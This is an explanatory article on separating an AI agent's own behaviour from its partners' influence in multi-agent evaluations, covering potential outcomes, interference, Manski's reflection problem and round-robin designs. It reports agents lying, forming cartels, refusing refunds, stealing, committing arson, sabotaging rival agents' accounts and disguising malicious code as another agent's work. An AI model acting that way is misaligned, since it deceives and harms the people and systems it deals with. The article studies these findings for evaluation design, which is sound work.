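# Causal attribution in evaluations where AI agents interact with each other

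## What it means to attribute behavior to a cause when agents interact

Causal attribution in AI evaluation means finding out which feature of a test produced the recorded behavior. This is easy when single chatbots answer a fixed list of questions, because every chatbot gets the same list and any difference in the answers comes from the chatbots or from chance. It is harder when AI agents bargain, collaborate or compete. Each agent reads the others' messages, so an agent's bad price or broken promise may be due as much to the agent it dealt with as to the agent itself. Agents are now taking on work in shared codebases and markets, and according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), contact between them will soon increase.

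### What an agent consists of, and what a run records

An AI agent is a trained model plus the software around it. Its *model identity* is the particular model that produces its actions, specified by developer, version and size. Its *persona* is the character, role or goal that its instructions give it. The *harness* is the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of model and harness together. Many harnesses keep a *memory*, a store of text from earlier in the run that the software gives back to the model later. Any other agent that the agent interacts with is a *partner*, whether ally or opponent. Everything else (rules, payoffs, tools, communication channels, group size, the harness itself) is the *environment*.

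Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company gave 69 employees each a $100 budget and a Claude agent. The agents negotiated with each other to trade the employees' belongings on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without human intervention. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

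One agent was selling a worn ten-year-old folding bike for an employee named Celine. Another was looking for a bike for Rowan and had instructions to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. When Opus ran both agents, Celine's suggested $75, Rowan's offered $55, and they settled on $65. When Haiku ran Celine's agent, it sold Rowan the same bike for $38.

An evaluator records both the transcript of such a run, which contains every message and action, and the outcome, which is the state of things at the end. These can conflict, as when an agent says it has booked a flight but the airline's database has no reservation.

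### Causal effects as differences between potential outcomes

It is natural to say that Opus earned Celine an extra $27. Whether that is right depends on what "earned" means, and the usual definition comes from Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, who built on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Take a unit *u* (here, the sale of this bike) and two settings of one factor, *t* and *c* (Opus sells, Haiku sells). The unit has two potential outcomes: the price it would fetch under *t* and the price it would fetch under *c*. The causal effect is the difference between them:

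Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

Everything else about the sale stays as it was. An effect is therefore always relative to an alternative. "The effect of Opus" has no meaning without a specified comparison, such as Haiku or Celine doing her own haggling.

A given sale happens once, under one setting, so nobody ever sees both prices. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. With software agents, an evaluator can reset everything and run the sale again with the other model, but Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, would still count the second sale as a different unit. This is reasonable because language models usually generate text partly at random, and the other agents in the second market were also making different offers, so some of the $27 may be due to chance.

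Holland's statistical solution gives up on the single sale and asks for an average over many:

T = E[Y(t)] − E[Y(c)]

where E stands for the average over all units. The data do not show these averages directly. They show the average price among the sellers who actually had Opus, which need not equal the average that *all* sellers would have got with Opus. Had the employees picked their own models, those with the most valuable goods might have picked Opus, and Opus sales would have looked lucrative even if the model made no difference. Random assignment cuts that link. A coin toss has nothing to do with the quality of anyone's bike, so the sellers who draw Opus resemble, on average, the sellers who draw Haiku, and the difference between the two observed averages estimates T.

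Across the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. That is much less than $27, but still noticeable when the mean price was about $20. Even this figure calls for caution, because Anthropic randomized the models and not the deals. An item has a price only if it sells, and the choice of model may affect which items sell and who buys them. The number of completed deals avoids this problem because every participant has one, even if it is zero. People completed about two more deals with Opus.

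### Confounding, interaction effects and interference

*Confounding* means that two possible causes vary together, so we cannot separate their effects. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their goods for roughly $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference in sale price fell to around $1 and was not statistically significant. Participants chose their own instructions rather than receiving them at random, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

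An *interaction effect* means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The term is statistical and has nothing to do with agents talking to each other. Suppose that switching the seller from Haiku to Opus adds $10 to the bike's price when Haiku is buying, but only $2 when Opus is buying. The interaction effect is then $8. To measure it an evaluator needs the price under all four combinations of seller and buyer:

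[P(Opus, Haiku) − P(Haiku, Haiku)] − [P(Opus, Opus) − P(Haiku, Opus)]

People often claim interaction effects without enough evidence. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 against Haiku buyers and $18.63 against Opus buyers, but these are only two of the four seller-buyer pairings, and the goods differed between them. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), a study of a buying and selling game, reports that sellers with a competitive or cunning persona did very well against altruistic or cooperative buyers, and that prices fell when the roles were reversed. It interprets this as a sign that certain combinations matter. But the same pattern would appear without any interaction effect if tough sellers raised every price by a fixed amount and tough buyers lowered every price by a fixed amount.

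*Interference* means that the treatment given to one agent changes the outcome of another. For example, if Rowan gets Opus, Celine gets less for her bike. Anthropic estimated this effect at an average of $2.45 per item, using a regression that compared sales of the same item across the four markets. The regression added one term for the seller's model to one for the buyer's, so it measured interference on the assumption that there was no interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one side's model did not depend on the other side's.

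### Why the standard assumption fails, and how to repair it

Most experimental statistics rests on the *stable unit treatment value assumption* (SUTVA), which states that a unit's potential outcomes do not depend on the treatments other units receive, and that each treatment comes in only one version that matters. Researchers often design experiments to make the first part true. In fertilizer trials, for example, they leave unfertilized strips between plots so that fertilizer from one does not leach into the next.

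Some experiments on language models easily meet the first part. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports a test of how the wording of a theory affects the program that a model writes from it. The test used 320 separate requests that shared no conversation or memory, so it is hard to see how one request could have affected another.

In a negotiation, the buyer's messages are the seller's input, so no strip of bare ground can separate the two without ending the negotiation. An evaluator therefore cannot assume there is no interference, though its size has to be measured. Imbens and Rubin give the example of two people with headaches in the same room, one of whom complains incessantly unless given an aspirin. Each person has four potential outcomes, because it matters whether the other took a tablet, and six different comparisons could each be called "the effect of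 aspirin". Celine's bike has four potential prices for the same reason. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) states the general rule that the difference between a unit's two outcomes can be attributed to that unit's own treatment only if the treatments of others do not affect those outcomes.

The second part of SUTVA is also hard to satisfy. "Bargain aggressively" meant something different in each employee's words, and *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes how a treatment written into a prompt can also alter the kind of person the model simulates. A single model name can also cover different versions. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) compared agents that had talked to one another with agents that had not. For one of their models, DeepSeek-V3, the runs with conversation used one provider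 identifier and the runs without it used another, so any difference between those runs might come from the conversation or from the model version.

The standard fix for interference is to use a larger unit. The evaluator treats the pair as the unit, rather than asking what Opus does to Celine, and assigns it one of four treatments: Opus sells to Opus, Opus sells to Haiku, Haiku sells to Opus, or Haiku sells to Haiku. Each pair then has a single price under each treatment, and the first part of SUTVA holds again as long as pairs do not affect each other.

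Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran (2008) analyzed partial interference, in which members of a group affect one another but groups do not. In their setup, the groups are fixed and the treatment varies among members, as when a third of one village and two thirds of the next are vaccinated. Fu, Samii and Wang (2026), in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, study the complementary case, in which people are randomly assigned to groups and everyone in a group gets the same treatment. They write a person's outcome as Y(z, A), where *z* is the group's treatment and *A* is the set of people in the group. One of their examples is an experiment on deliberation in five-person groups, which varied the number of women and the decision rule (unanimity or majority). How a woman participates may depend on both the rule and who else is in her group. The experiment can estimate the effect of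 the rule averaged over the groups she might have been assigned to, and that average is specific to the population from which the group members were drawn.

The repair works only if the unit includes every agent that affects the outcome. In *Project Deal*, agents outside a pair could affect its price. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested parties bid it up to $65. The safe unit there is the whole market, and Anthropic had four markets. The count of deals has the same problem, because some of the extra deals that Opus agents closed may be deals that Haiku agents lost. If so, giving everyone Opus would not give everyone two more deals.

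### Four questions that sound like one

The question "Did Opus cause the high price?" can mean at least four things. Each meaning requires a different comparison and, when the behavior is harmful, a different remedy.

| Question | Comparison in the bike sale | Remedy it points to |
|---|---|---|
| What does this model tend to do? | Change the seller's model, average over many buyers, and record the seller's own offers | Retrain the model |
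| What does it do to others? | Change the seller's model and record the buyers' offers and concessions | Re-prompt or retrain the partners |
| What does this pairing produce? | Run all four combinations and see what the separate seller and buyer effects leave unexplained | Restrict who meets whom |
| What does the setting produce? | Keep both agents and change a rule, such as whether rivals may bid | Change the rules |

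You can't distinguish the top two rows by price alone, because the buyer and seller set the price together. The transcript helps because it includes the opening ask, which the seller makes before any buyer has replied and which is therefore fairly good evidence of the seller's own tendency. Haiku opened at $40 for the ruby, and Opus opened at $60. The buyers also influenced what happened next, when the Haiku agent came down to $35 and the Opus agent's price rose. In another set of simulated sales, with older models, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that the choice of seller model affected the results far more than the choice of buyer model. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6% in the price reduction they won, so someone who tested buyers only against that seller would conclude that they were about equally good.

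Evaluators also need to separate the effects of the model from those of its persona, or they may retrain a model when a new prompt would be enough. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) kept the prompts fixed in a set of supply-chain negotiations, so differences in instructions could not explain the differences between stronger and weaker models. In *Project Deal*, the choice of model affected the results but the aggressive instructions made no detectable difference, which suggests that re-prompting would not have helped the people Haiku represented very much.

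Effects of the setting are easy to mistake for effects of the partner. Zheng and colleagues gave a short personality questionnaire to eight copies of one model before and after thirty rounds of conversation, and added up how far each copy's scores on five traits moved. In both scenarios tested, copies that had talked moved about 0.9 points further than copies that had not. But copies that spent the same number of steps writing alone moved about 0.7 points further than that baseline. Roughly three quarters of the apparent influence of other agents therefore occurred without a partner, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

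Safety teams act on causal attributions. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude agents lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market where AI-run businesses compete. Anthropic traced this behavior to business-specific training and to training meant to make the model resist hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when the company dropped that training. The fault was in the model, so retraining was the right remedy. The case is still awkward because part of the training was itself a response to what other agents might do to Claude.

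Choosing a better model is not an obvious fix when a team of agents behaves less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and Matthews, 2026) found no clear trend in this gap as models became more capable, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another. Letting the agents criticize each other's work or coordinate in a group chat did not reliably help either. Putting one agent in charge of safety, which is a change of persona, did restore the behavior of a single agent. So did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, which changes what everyone on the team has to read. There is less evidence for restricting which models are paired. Anderson advises that the model monitoring a group of agents should come from a different family than the agents, because copies of one model may go wrong together. That is a judgment drawn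 from recent incidents, and testing it would take an experiment that varied the monitor and the agents separately.

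## Why groups of identical models cannot separate an agent from its partners

An obvious way to compare models in a multi-agent setting is to fill the setting with copies of one model, record what happens, and repeat with copies of another. Only the model changes between runs, but it changes for every agent at once, so each agent gets new partners along with its new model.

### Five simulated worlds

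*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days. Each agent has a role, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for actions such as voting and arson. An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents can earn by winning a vote of their peers, receive as gifts or steal. The instructions and tool descriptions label violence, theft and arson as crimes.

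The researchers ran five versions of this world. Four used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models. Roles, rules, tools and starting resources were the same throughout. Crime totals come from the company's blog post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*:

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
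| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Emergence AI ran each version of the world several times, and these figures come from one representative run of each. It reported that the numbers varied between runs but the general character of each world did not, so the gap between 0 and 683 is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are hard to judge without the figures from the other runs.

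Many readers took the results as verdicts on the models. Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), ran under a headline calling Claude "the safest". The title of an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), attributes the collapse to Grok.

Akkil and colleagues interpret their results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In defining their crime measure, they write that a high count under identical rules shows a propensity "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". Yet one of their main findings is that agents running the same model behaved differently in the mixed world, and they conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. They also ask readers not to treat their observations as causal claims about the models.

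Identical rules do exclude the rules as the cause of the difference between worlds. They don't exclude the partners. Write Y(*a*, *b*) for the number of crimes that an agent commits when it runs on model *a* and its nine partners run on model *b*. Comparing the Gemini world with the Claude world gives

Y(Gemini, Gemini) − Y(Claude, Claude)

To learn what a Gemini agent itself contributes, we would want to replace one Claude agent with a Gemini agent and leave the other nine alone:

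Y(Gemini, Claude) − Y(Claude, Claude)

None of the four single-model worlds contains a Gemini agent among nine Claude agents, so running them more times cannot produce this number.

On the first day of the Grok world, an agent called Blackbox punched one called Anchor, who punched back within the minute. Ninety minutes later, the agents had turned to theft and threats. Copies of a model that attacks without provocation would produce a log like this, but so would copies of a model that rarely starts a fight and always hits back, once one of them had thrown a punch. Among peaceful partners, the second model would be nearly harmless.

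### The same models in mixed company

In the mixed world each model ran only two or three of the ten agents. Akkil and colleagues compare how often each model's agents broke the rules there with how often they did so among copies of themselves:

| Model | Its roles in the mixed world | Violations per 100 actions, among copies | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Resource strategist, behavior analyst, conflict mediator | 5.3 | 4.2 |
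| Grok | Intelligence specialist, scientist, capability architect | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Explorer, innovation leader | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | Risk researcher, community anchor | 0.0 | 0.04 |

Gemini agents were violent in both worlds and Claude agents hardly ever were, but Grok's rate of violence was ten times lower in the mixed world than among copies. Akkil and colleagues think the law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents. They may be right, but Grok's roles changed along with its partners. Its rate among copies averages all ten roles, while its rate in the mixed world covers only three. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world had rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6, so roles could matter a great deal, though some of that spread may come from what happened to each agent. The researchers released their logs, so someone could compare the same three Grok roles in both worlds.

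The risk researcher, Kade, committed 0.07 violations per 100 actions when Claude ran it in the mixed world and 3.6 when Grok ran it among nine other Grok agents. Akkil and colleagues cite this difference to show that the model matters more than the role, but the comparison changes both the model and the partners.

Comparing Kade across the two worlds is more useful, because Claude ran it in both. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed world. These counts alone are weak evidence of a difference. At the mixed world's rate, we would expect only 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, and if violations were independent, there would be none about a quarter of the time.

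The log is better evidence. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice, and those were Kade's only violations in the run. Flora's behavior seems very likely to have provoked them. The episode doesn't establish Emergence AI's further suggestion that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Perhaps Claude would always have retaliated against an arsonist, and this never showed in the Claude world because nobody there burned anything down.

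Lying followed a different pattern from violence. The Claude world had the most confirmed lies, 18, and nearly all were agents claiming to be poor while they held unspent credits. In the mixed world, none of the 12 confirmed lies came from Claude agents. This difference may not mean that Claude agents lie less in mixed company. A lie sent to five agents counts as five, and the Claude world's flagged messages came from only about six episodes. With two Claude agents instead of ten, the mixed world could easily have had no such episodes by chance.

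The mixed world's crime total is also difficult to interpret. The blog post reports 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime there may have levelled off because the population developed some restraint. But Emergence AI dates the plateau to when seven of the ten agents died, so crime may have levelled off because fewer agents were left to commit it.

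### Three copies in a turf war

Anthropic published a more tightly controlled experiment in August 2026. In each episode, three copies of one model worked on the same Python program on a shared server. Each copy was told to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon took one another for saboteurs and retaliated by disabling each other's accounts, running scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguising malicious code as another agent's work.

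Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic attributes the escalation to these two models' "recurring inability to consider the goals of others".

Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large over so many episodes. The experiment therefore establishes how a group of three copies of each model behaves in this conflict. It provides weaker evidence about a single copy, because the outcome depends on all three agents. A truce, for instance, required all three to agree. If each agent were willing to settle 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be willing in only 0.8³, or 51%, of episodes. A modest difference between individual agents can therefore become a large one between groups. We also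 don't know how one Mythos 5 agent would fare against two Sonnet 4.6 agents. It might talk them into a truce, or it might lock them out, as Mythos-class models often did before making peace.

Sonnet 4.6 also ran the Claude world. Ten copies of it spent 15 days in Emergence World without a punch, theft or fire, while three copies in the server migration fought within an afternoon. Every partner in both cases was another Sonnet 4.6, so the partners' model cannot explain the contrast. The cause must be in the instructions or the environment, which offer several possible explanations. For example, the migration agents had incompatible orders, while the agents in Emergence World saw a warning on every criminal tool. Neither result is enough to conclude that Sonnet 4.6 is peaceful or prone to escalation in general.

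### The reflection problem

Social scientists faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Teenagers at the same school tend to resemble one another in whether they drop out. They may be influencing each other, they may have been similar to begin with, or they may all have the same bad teachers. The economist Charles Manski named this the *reflection problem*. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) examines when a researcher who observes only a population's behavior can infer that a group's average behavior influences its members. A later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), explains the name. Someone who knows nothing about optics and watches a person and their mirror image move together cannot tell which one causes the other to move, or whether something else moves both.

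A simple version of Manski's model shows what goes wrong. Suppose an agent's rate of violations is

y = a + b·m

where *a* is its own tendency, *m* is the average rate in its group and *b* is how strongly the group influences it. Anything in the environment that affects all the agents equally also ends up in *a*. In a group of copies every agent has the same *a*, so averaging over the group gives m = a + b·m, and therefore

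m = a / (1 − b)

The Grok world had 4.6 violations per 100 actions. This rate fits an agent with a tendency of 4.6 that ignores its partners (*b* = 0) and, equally well, an agent with a tendency of 0.46 that follows them closely (*b* = 0.9). Another hundred Grok worlds would measure the rate more precisely but would not distinguish between these two agents. Anthropic's 120 episodes per model have the same limitation.

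Adding worlds that run on other models doesn't help either. In the working-paper version, Manski (1991) proves that the data cannot determine *b* when whatever defines the group also fixes the characteristics that drive behavior. Single-model worlds meet this condition because the world an agent is in determines its model. Differences in role within each world don't solve the problem, because all the worlds have the same ten roles, and Manski shows that characteristics whose average is the same in every group cannot determine *b* either.

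Some of Anthropic's other experiments show how alike copies can be without influencing each other. In a writing workshop, agents in several separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in different runs could not have copied each other, so the match must come from the model or the shared setup. Within a single run, the cause is harder to identify. In a pricing game, agents with no private channel matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. They may have been following each other, but they also had the same model and costs, so some of the matching may have come from making the same calculations independently.

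Manski mentions a solution, which is to randomly assign individuals to groups of different compositions. The mixed world is a step toward this, but it has only one composition and one fixed assignment of models to roles.

### Should safety tests examine the model or the system?

If partners matter this much, certifying models one at a time may be a mistake. Akkil and colleagues argue that the proper unit of safety analysis is the deployed system, meaning the agents, their environment and the feedback between them. They cite a proof that a suitable prompt can bring out any behavior that a model has some probability of producing. Other agents constantly write prompts that no tester has seen. But the proof concerns adversarial prompts and doesn't show how often an ordinary partner would produce one by chance.

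Experiments that rearrange the same agents provide more direct evidence. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that outcomes varied dramatically when researchers changed only the order in which the agents acted, although every agent had instructions to follow the same standards. Separate tests of each agent could not have predicted this, because the agents were the same in every order. The result supports the claim that structure matters, but not the stronger claim in the paper's full title that safety does not depend on the model's scale or alignment, since an outcome can depend on both structure and the model.

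The experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* suggest that much of the safety gap between teams and single agents came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents stayed within their own assignments, which is usually good behavior, so none of them looked after the safety of the whole. A test of a single agent would miss this, because a lone agent has no one to leave the problem to. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) adds a practical reason to study systems, since people can design the rules by which agents interact and so make a system safer without retraining anything.

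The best argument for testing individual models is that there are too many systems to test each one. Even in one town with one set of rules, four models can fill ten distinct roles in 4¹⁰ ways, which is more than a million. A developer releasing a model does not know which of these combinations it will end up in. Unless some of what we learn about a model in one group carries over to the next, every new deployment has to be evaluated from scratch.

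Some of a model's behavior does seem to carry over between settings. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports distinct patterns of behavior for different models in 18 runs where agents had no task, and partners can't have caused those patterns. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), differences in how models played games persisted when the researchers gave the agents different personalities. Developers already rely on this sort of stability. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to provoke misaligned behavior on models from six developers, including its own.

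A tendency that shows up in one kind of test may not predict behavior in another. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) compared agents' profiles with their later behavior toward other agents. Across model sizes and families, the profiles predicted broad trends but failed the finer tests. This is a reason to measure tendencies by observing agents with a range of partners rather than by asking them questions.

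The main question is how well a model's behavior in one group predicts its behavior in another, which experiments can measure. In Emergence World, the single-model runs would have predicted Gemini's and Claude's behavior in mixed groups well, but Grok's very badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of the arrangement itself: in all four environments, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. But the particular problems, such as stalling or overriding other users' requests, varied considerably with the model and the environment. Advocates of system testing are right that a good score in isolation isn't enough to justify deployment, but a developer can hardly decide what to retrain without something like it.

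### When a group of copies is the right test

Sometimes people intend to deploy a group of agents that all run on the same model. Anthropic set 45 agents to search open-source software for security flaws, coordinating through a shared forum. A swarm running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and one running on Opus 4.8 found 41. Anyone choosing between those two swarms will replace all 45 agents at once, so the difference between the swarms is the effect they care about. They don't need to know how much of it comes from each agent's own skill and how much from having better partners.

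Copies of one model also fail in ways that might not show up in a mixed group. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, they all adopted the tactic of checking the queue many times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. A tester who had mixed in other models to make attribution clearer might never have seen this failure, which a company needs to know about before it deploys many copies of one model.

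The test stops matching the deployment once the interacting agents are no longer identical. This happens when the operator upgrades a few agents at a time, or when the fleet starts dealing with other companies' agents, which, as Anthropic notes, presumably "won't all be Claudes".

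## Round-robin designs and how to split their results

The solution Manski mentions, randomly assigning agents to groups of different composition, is easiest when the groups are pairs. In a *round-robin design*, every model is paired with every other. Six models make 15 pairings, or 21 if each is also paired with itself. The results fit into a square table with a row for each acting model and a column for each partner. Testing each model only with copies of itself fills only the diagonal of this table. The remaining cells let an evaluator work out how much of a behavior comes from the agent, how much from its partner and how much from the combination of the two.

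### The social relations model

Social psychologists developed the method to study people. Rebecca Warner, David Kenny and Michael Stoto published it in 1979, and Kenny and La Voie set it out more fully in 1984 as the *social relations model*. It treats what agent *i* does when it meets agent *j* as a sum:

y_ij = mean + actor_i + partner_j + pair_ij + error

Suppose *y* is the percentage of rounds in which an agent cooperates. The mean is the average of *y* over the whole table. The *actor effect* is how far agent *i*'s cooperation, across all its partners, departs from that mean. The *partner effect* is how far agent *j* raises or lowers its partners' cooperation. The *pair effect* is what remains in this pairing after removing the other two effects, and the error is the variation between matches of the same two agents.

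*A Dyadic IRT Model* (Gin, Sim and colleagues, 2019) applied an extended version to speed dating among students at Columbia University. A student might give everyone high ratings (an actor effect), get high ratings from everyone (a partner effect), or like one person more than either habit would predict (a pair effect). The data showed clear signs of pair effects, with mutual attraction that the two students' general tendencies could not explain. If each student had gone on only one date, a high rating would have fit all three explanations, and nobody could have told them apart.

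An evaluator, unlike the organizers of a speed-dating session, can swap one participant's model for another while holding the partner, persona and environment fixed. The difference between two cells in the same column therefore estimates a causal effect of model identity for that partner and setting.

### A worked example with three models

Suppose three models play many matches of a game in which each side can cooperate or not. The table shows how often, in percent, the model in each row cooperates with the model in each column.

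| Acting model | Toward A | Toward B | Toward C | Row average | Actor effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 25 | 60 | +20 |
| B | 65 | 50 | 35 | 50 | +10 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | −30 |
| Column average | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | |
| Partner effect | +20 | 0 | −20 | | |

The mean is 40. Model A averages 60 across its partners, so its actor effect is +20. Other models (and A itself) average 60 when A is the partner, so its partner effect is also +20.

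To find a pair effect, add the mean, the actor effect and the partner effect, and subtract the total from the observed rate. For A toward C the total is 40 + 20 − 20 = 40. The observed rate is 25, so the pair effect is −15. Doing this for every cell gives:

| Acting model | Toward A | Toward B | Toward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +15 | 0 | −15 |
| B | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| C | −10 | 0 | +10 |

Now compare the models in self-play, where A cooperates 95% of the time and C never does. The 95-point gap splits into

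[20 − (−30)] + [20 − (−20)] + [15 − 10] = 50 + 40 + 5

Of the 95-point gap between A and C in self-play, 50 points come from A being the more cooperative model. Another 40 arise because A's partners are also A, which draws cooperation from every model, while C's partners are also C, which discourages it. The remaining 5 come from pair effects. Someone who ran only self-play would probably attribute all 95 points to A being more cooperative.

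The 50 points are an average over the three partners. Replacing C with A raises cooperation by 75 points when the partner is A, by 50 when it is B and by 25 when it is C. The 25 points are the effect of putting one agent of a different model among partners that stay the same, a kind of effect that Emergence World could not measure. Weighting the partners differently would change the actor effects, so a separate section covers the choice of partners.

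In the table, the pair effect of +10 for C toward C is an artifact of adding percentages close to their lower limit. The sum predicts 40 − 30 − 20 = −10, but no agent can cooperate less than 0% of the time. The effect therefore doesn't mean that C is more cooperative toward its copies. A common fix is to add the effects on an underlying scale without limits and then convert the total to a probability. *Tutorial* (Koster, Leckie and colleagues, 2019) does this for yes-or-no outcomes.

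### Telling pair effects from noise

If A and C play only once, we can't tell whether A's low cooperation is a stable feature of the pairing or bad luck in that match. Kenny and La Voie's version of the model therefore includes repeated measurements of each pair. The pair effect stays the same across repeats while the error varies, so averaging shrinks the error and leaves the pair effect.

Suppose cooperation varies between matches of the same pair with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 20 matches then has a standard error of 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. A pair effect of −15 would be easy to distinguish from noise, but one of +5 would not. Actor and partner effects are easier to estimate because each uses a whole row or column.

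*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) matched language models and classic strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and ran each pairing with 20 random seeds. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) held a similar contest but ran each tournament condition only once. Most of their tournaments opened with a round of 276 matches among two copies each of 12 agent types. Any two different types met four times in that round, and the two copies of a type met once, which is very little evidence about any single pairing. The distinctive styles they report, such as ruthlessness in Google's Gemini models and forgiveness in Anthropic's Claude, are better supported because they rest on many pairings and, for Gemini, on several tournaments.

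Repeat pairings are cleaner with AI agents than with people because an evaluator can wipe an agent's memory between matches, whereas two students who meet again remember their first date.

Each match produces two outcomes, one for each side, and their errors are usually correlated. In one match, A might cooperate with B 75% of the time, and B with A 80%. In the next, a chance defection early on might lower those rates to 45% and 50%. The averages are the 60 and 65 in the table, but the two rates rose and fell together, so they are not independent evidence. In haggling the correlation is negative, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. Analysts can account for the correlation by including it in the model, or by resampling whole matches rather than individual agents when estimating uncertainty.

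### Two kinds of reciprocity

*Generalized reciprocity* is the correlation between actor effects and partner effects. It is positive when types that cooperate more also draw more cooperation from others. In the worked example, the actor effects are +20, +10 and −30 and the partner effects are +20, 0 and −20, so the correlation is about 0.94. It would be negative if everyone took advantage of the generous types.

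*Dyadic reciprocity* is the correlation between the two pair effects in the same pairing. It measures whether two agents match each other beyond what their general habits would predict. In the example, A and C each cooperate with the other less than expected, A by 15 points and C by 10.

Generalized and dyadic reciprocity can differ a lot. Koster and colleagues analyze a survey in which employees of a high-tech firm named the co-workers they turned to for advice. Generalized reciprocity was 0.34, with a large margin of error, so employees who sought a lot of advice were perhaps only slightly more likely to be popular advisers. Dyadic reciprocity was 0.73, so if one employee named another more readily than both people's habits would suggest, the other was likely to name them back. Each employee answered only once, so the dyadic figure combines lasting relationships with one-time error.

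Similar behavior on both sides of a match isn't enough to establish dyadic reciprocity. In the formula that Gin and colleagues give, the covariance between the two sides is

Cov(y_ij, y_ji) = 2 Cov(actor, partner) + Cov(pair_ij, pair_ji)

plus any covariance between the errors. A and C cooperate with each other at nearly the same rate, 25% and 20%, which might look like tit for tat. But their actor and partner effects already predict similar rates of 40% and 30%. The matching would be there, though at a higher level, even if neither treated the other specially.

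### When a model meets itself

In round-robin studies of people, the diagonal of the results table is empty because no one is paired with themselves. A model can be paired with a copy of itself, so an evaluator has to decide what to do with the result. Self-play may be a special case because copies may reason the same way, share communication habits or recognize one another. A later section discusses whether copies recognize one another.

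The decision can change the ranking. Leaving the diagonal out of the worked example and fitting the model to the other six cells gives these results:

| Model | Actor effect with self-play | Actor effect without self-play | Self-play rate predicted from other pairings | Actual self-play rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +13.3 | 62.5 | 95 |
| B | +10 | +18.3 | 62.5 | 50 |
| C | −30 | −31.7 | below 0 | 0 |

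B is now the most cooperative model. A was ahead only because it cooperates with its own copies 32.5 points more than its behavior with other models would predict. These estimates come from a fit rather than from row averages because each row now omits a different partner. A's row, for example, omits A, the partner that draws the most cooperation.

The dyadic reciprocity between A and C also vanishes, and their pair effects shrink to −2.5 and +2.5. A round robin without self-play needs at least four models to measure dyadic reciprocity, because with three, the mean, actor effects and partner effects use five of the six degrees of freedom.

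Evaluators who expect a model to interact mostly with other models should probably estimate the effects from mixed pairings and separately report how far self-play results depart from what those effects predict. If the departure is small, including self-play in the estimates makes little difference.

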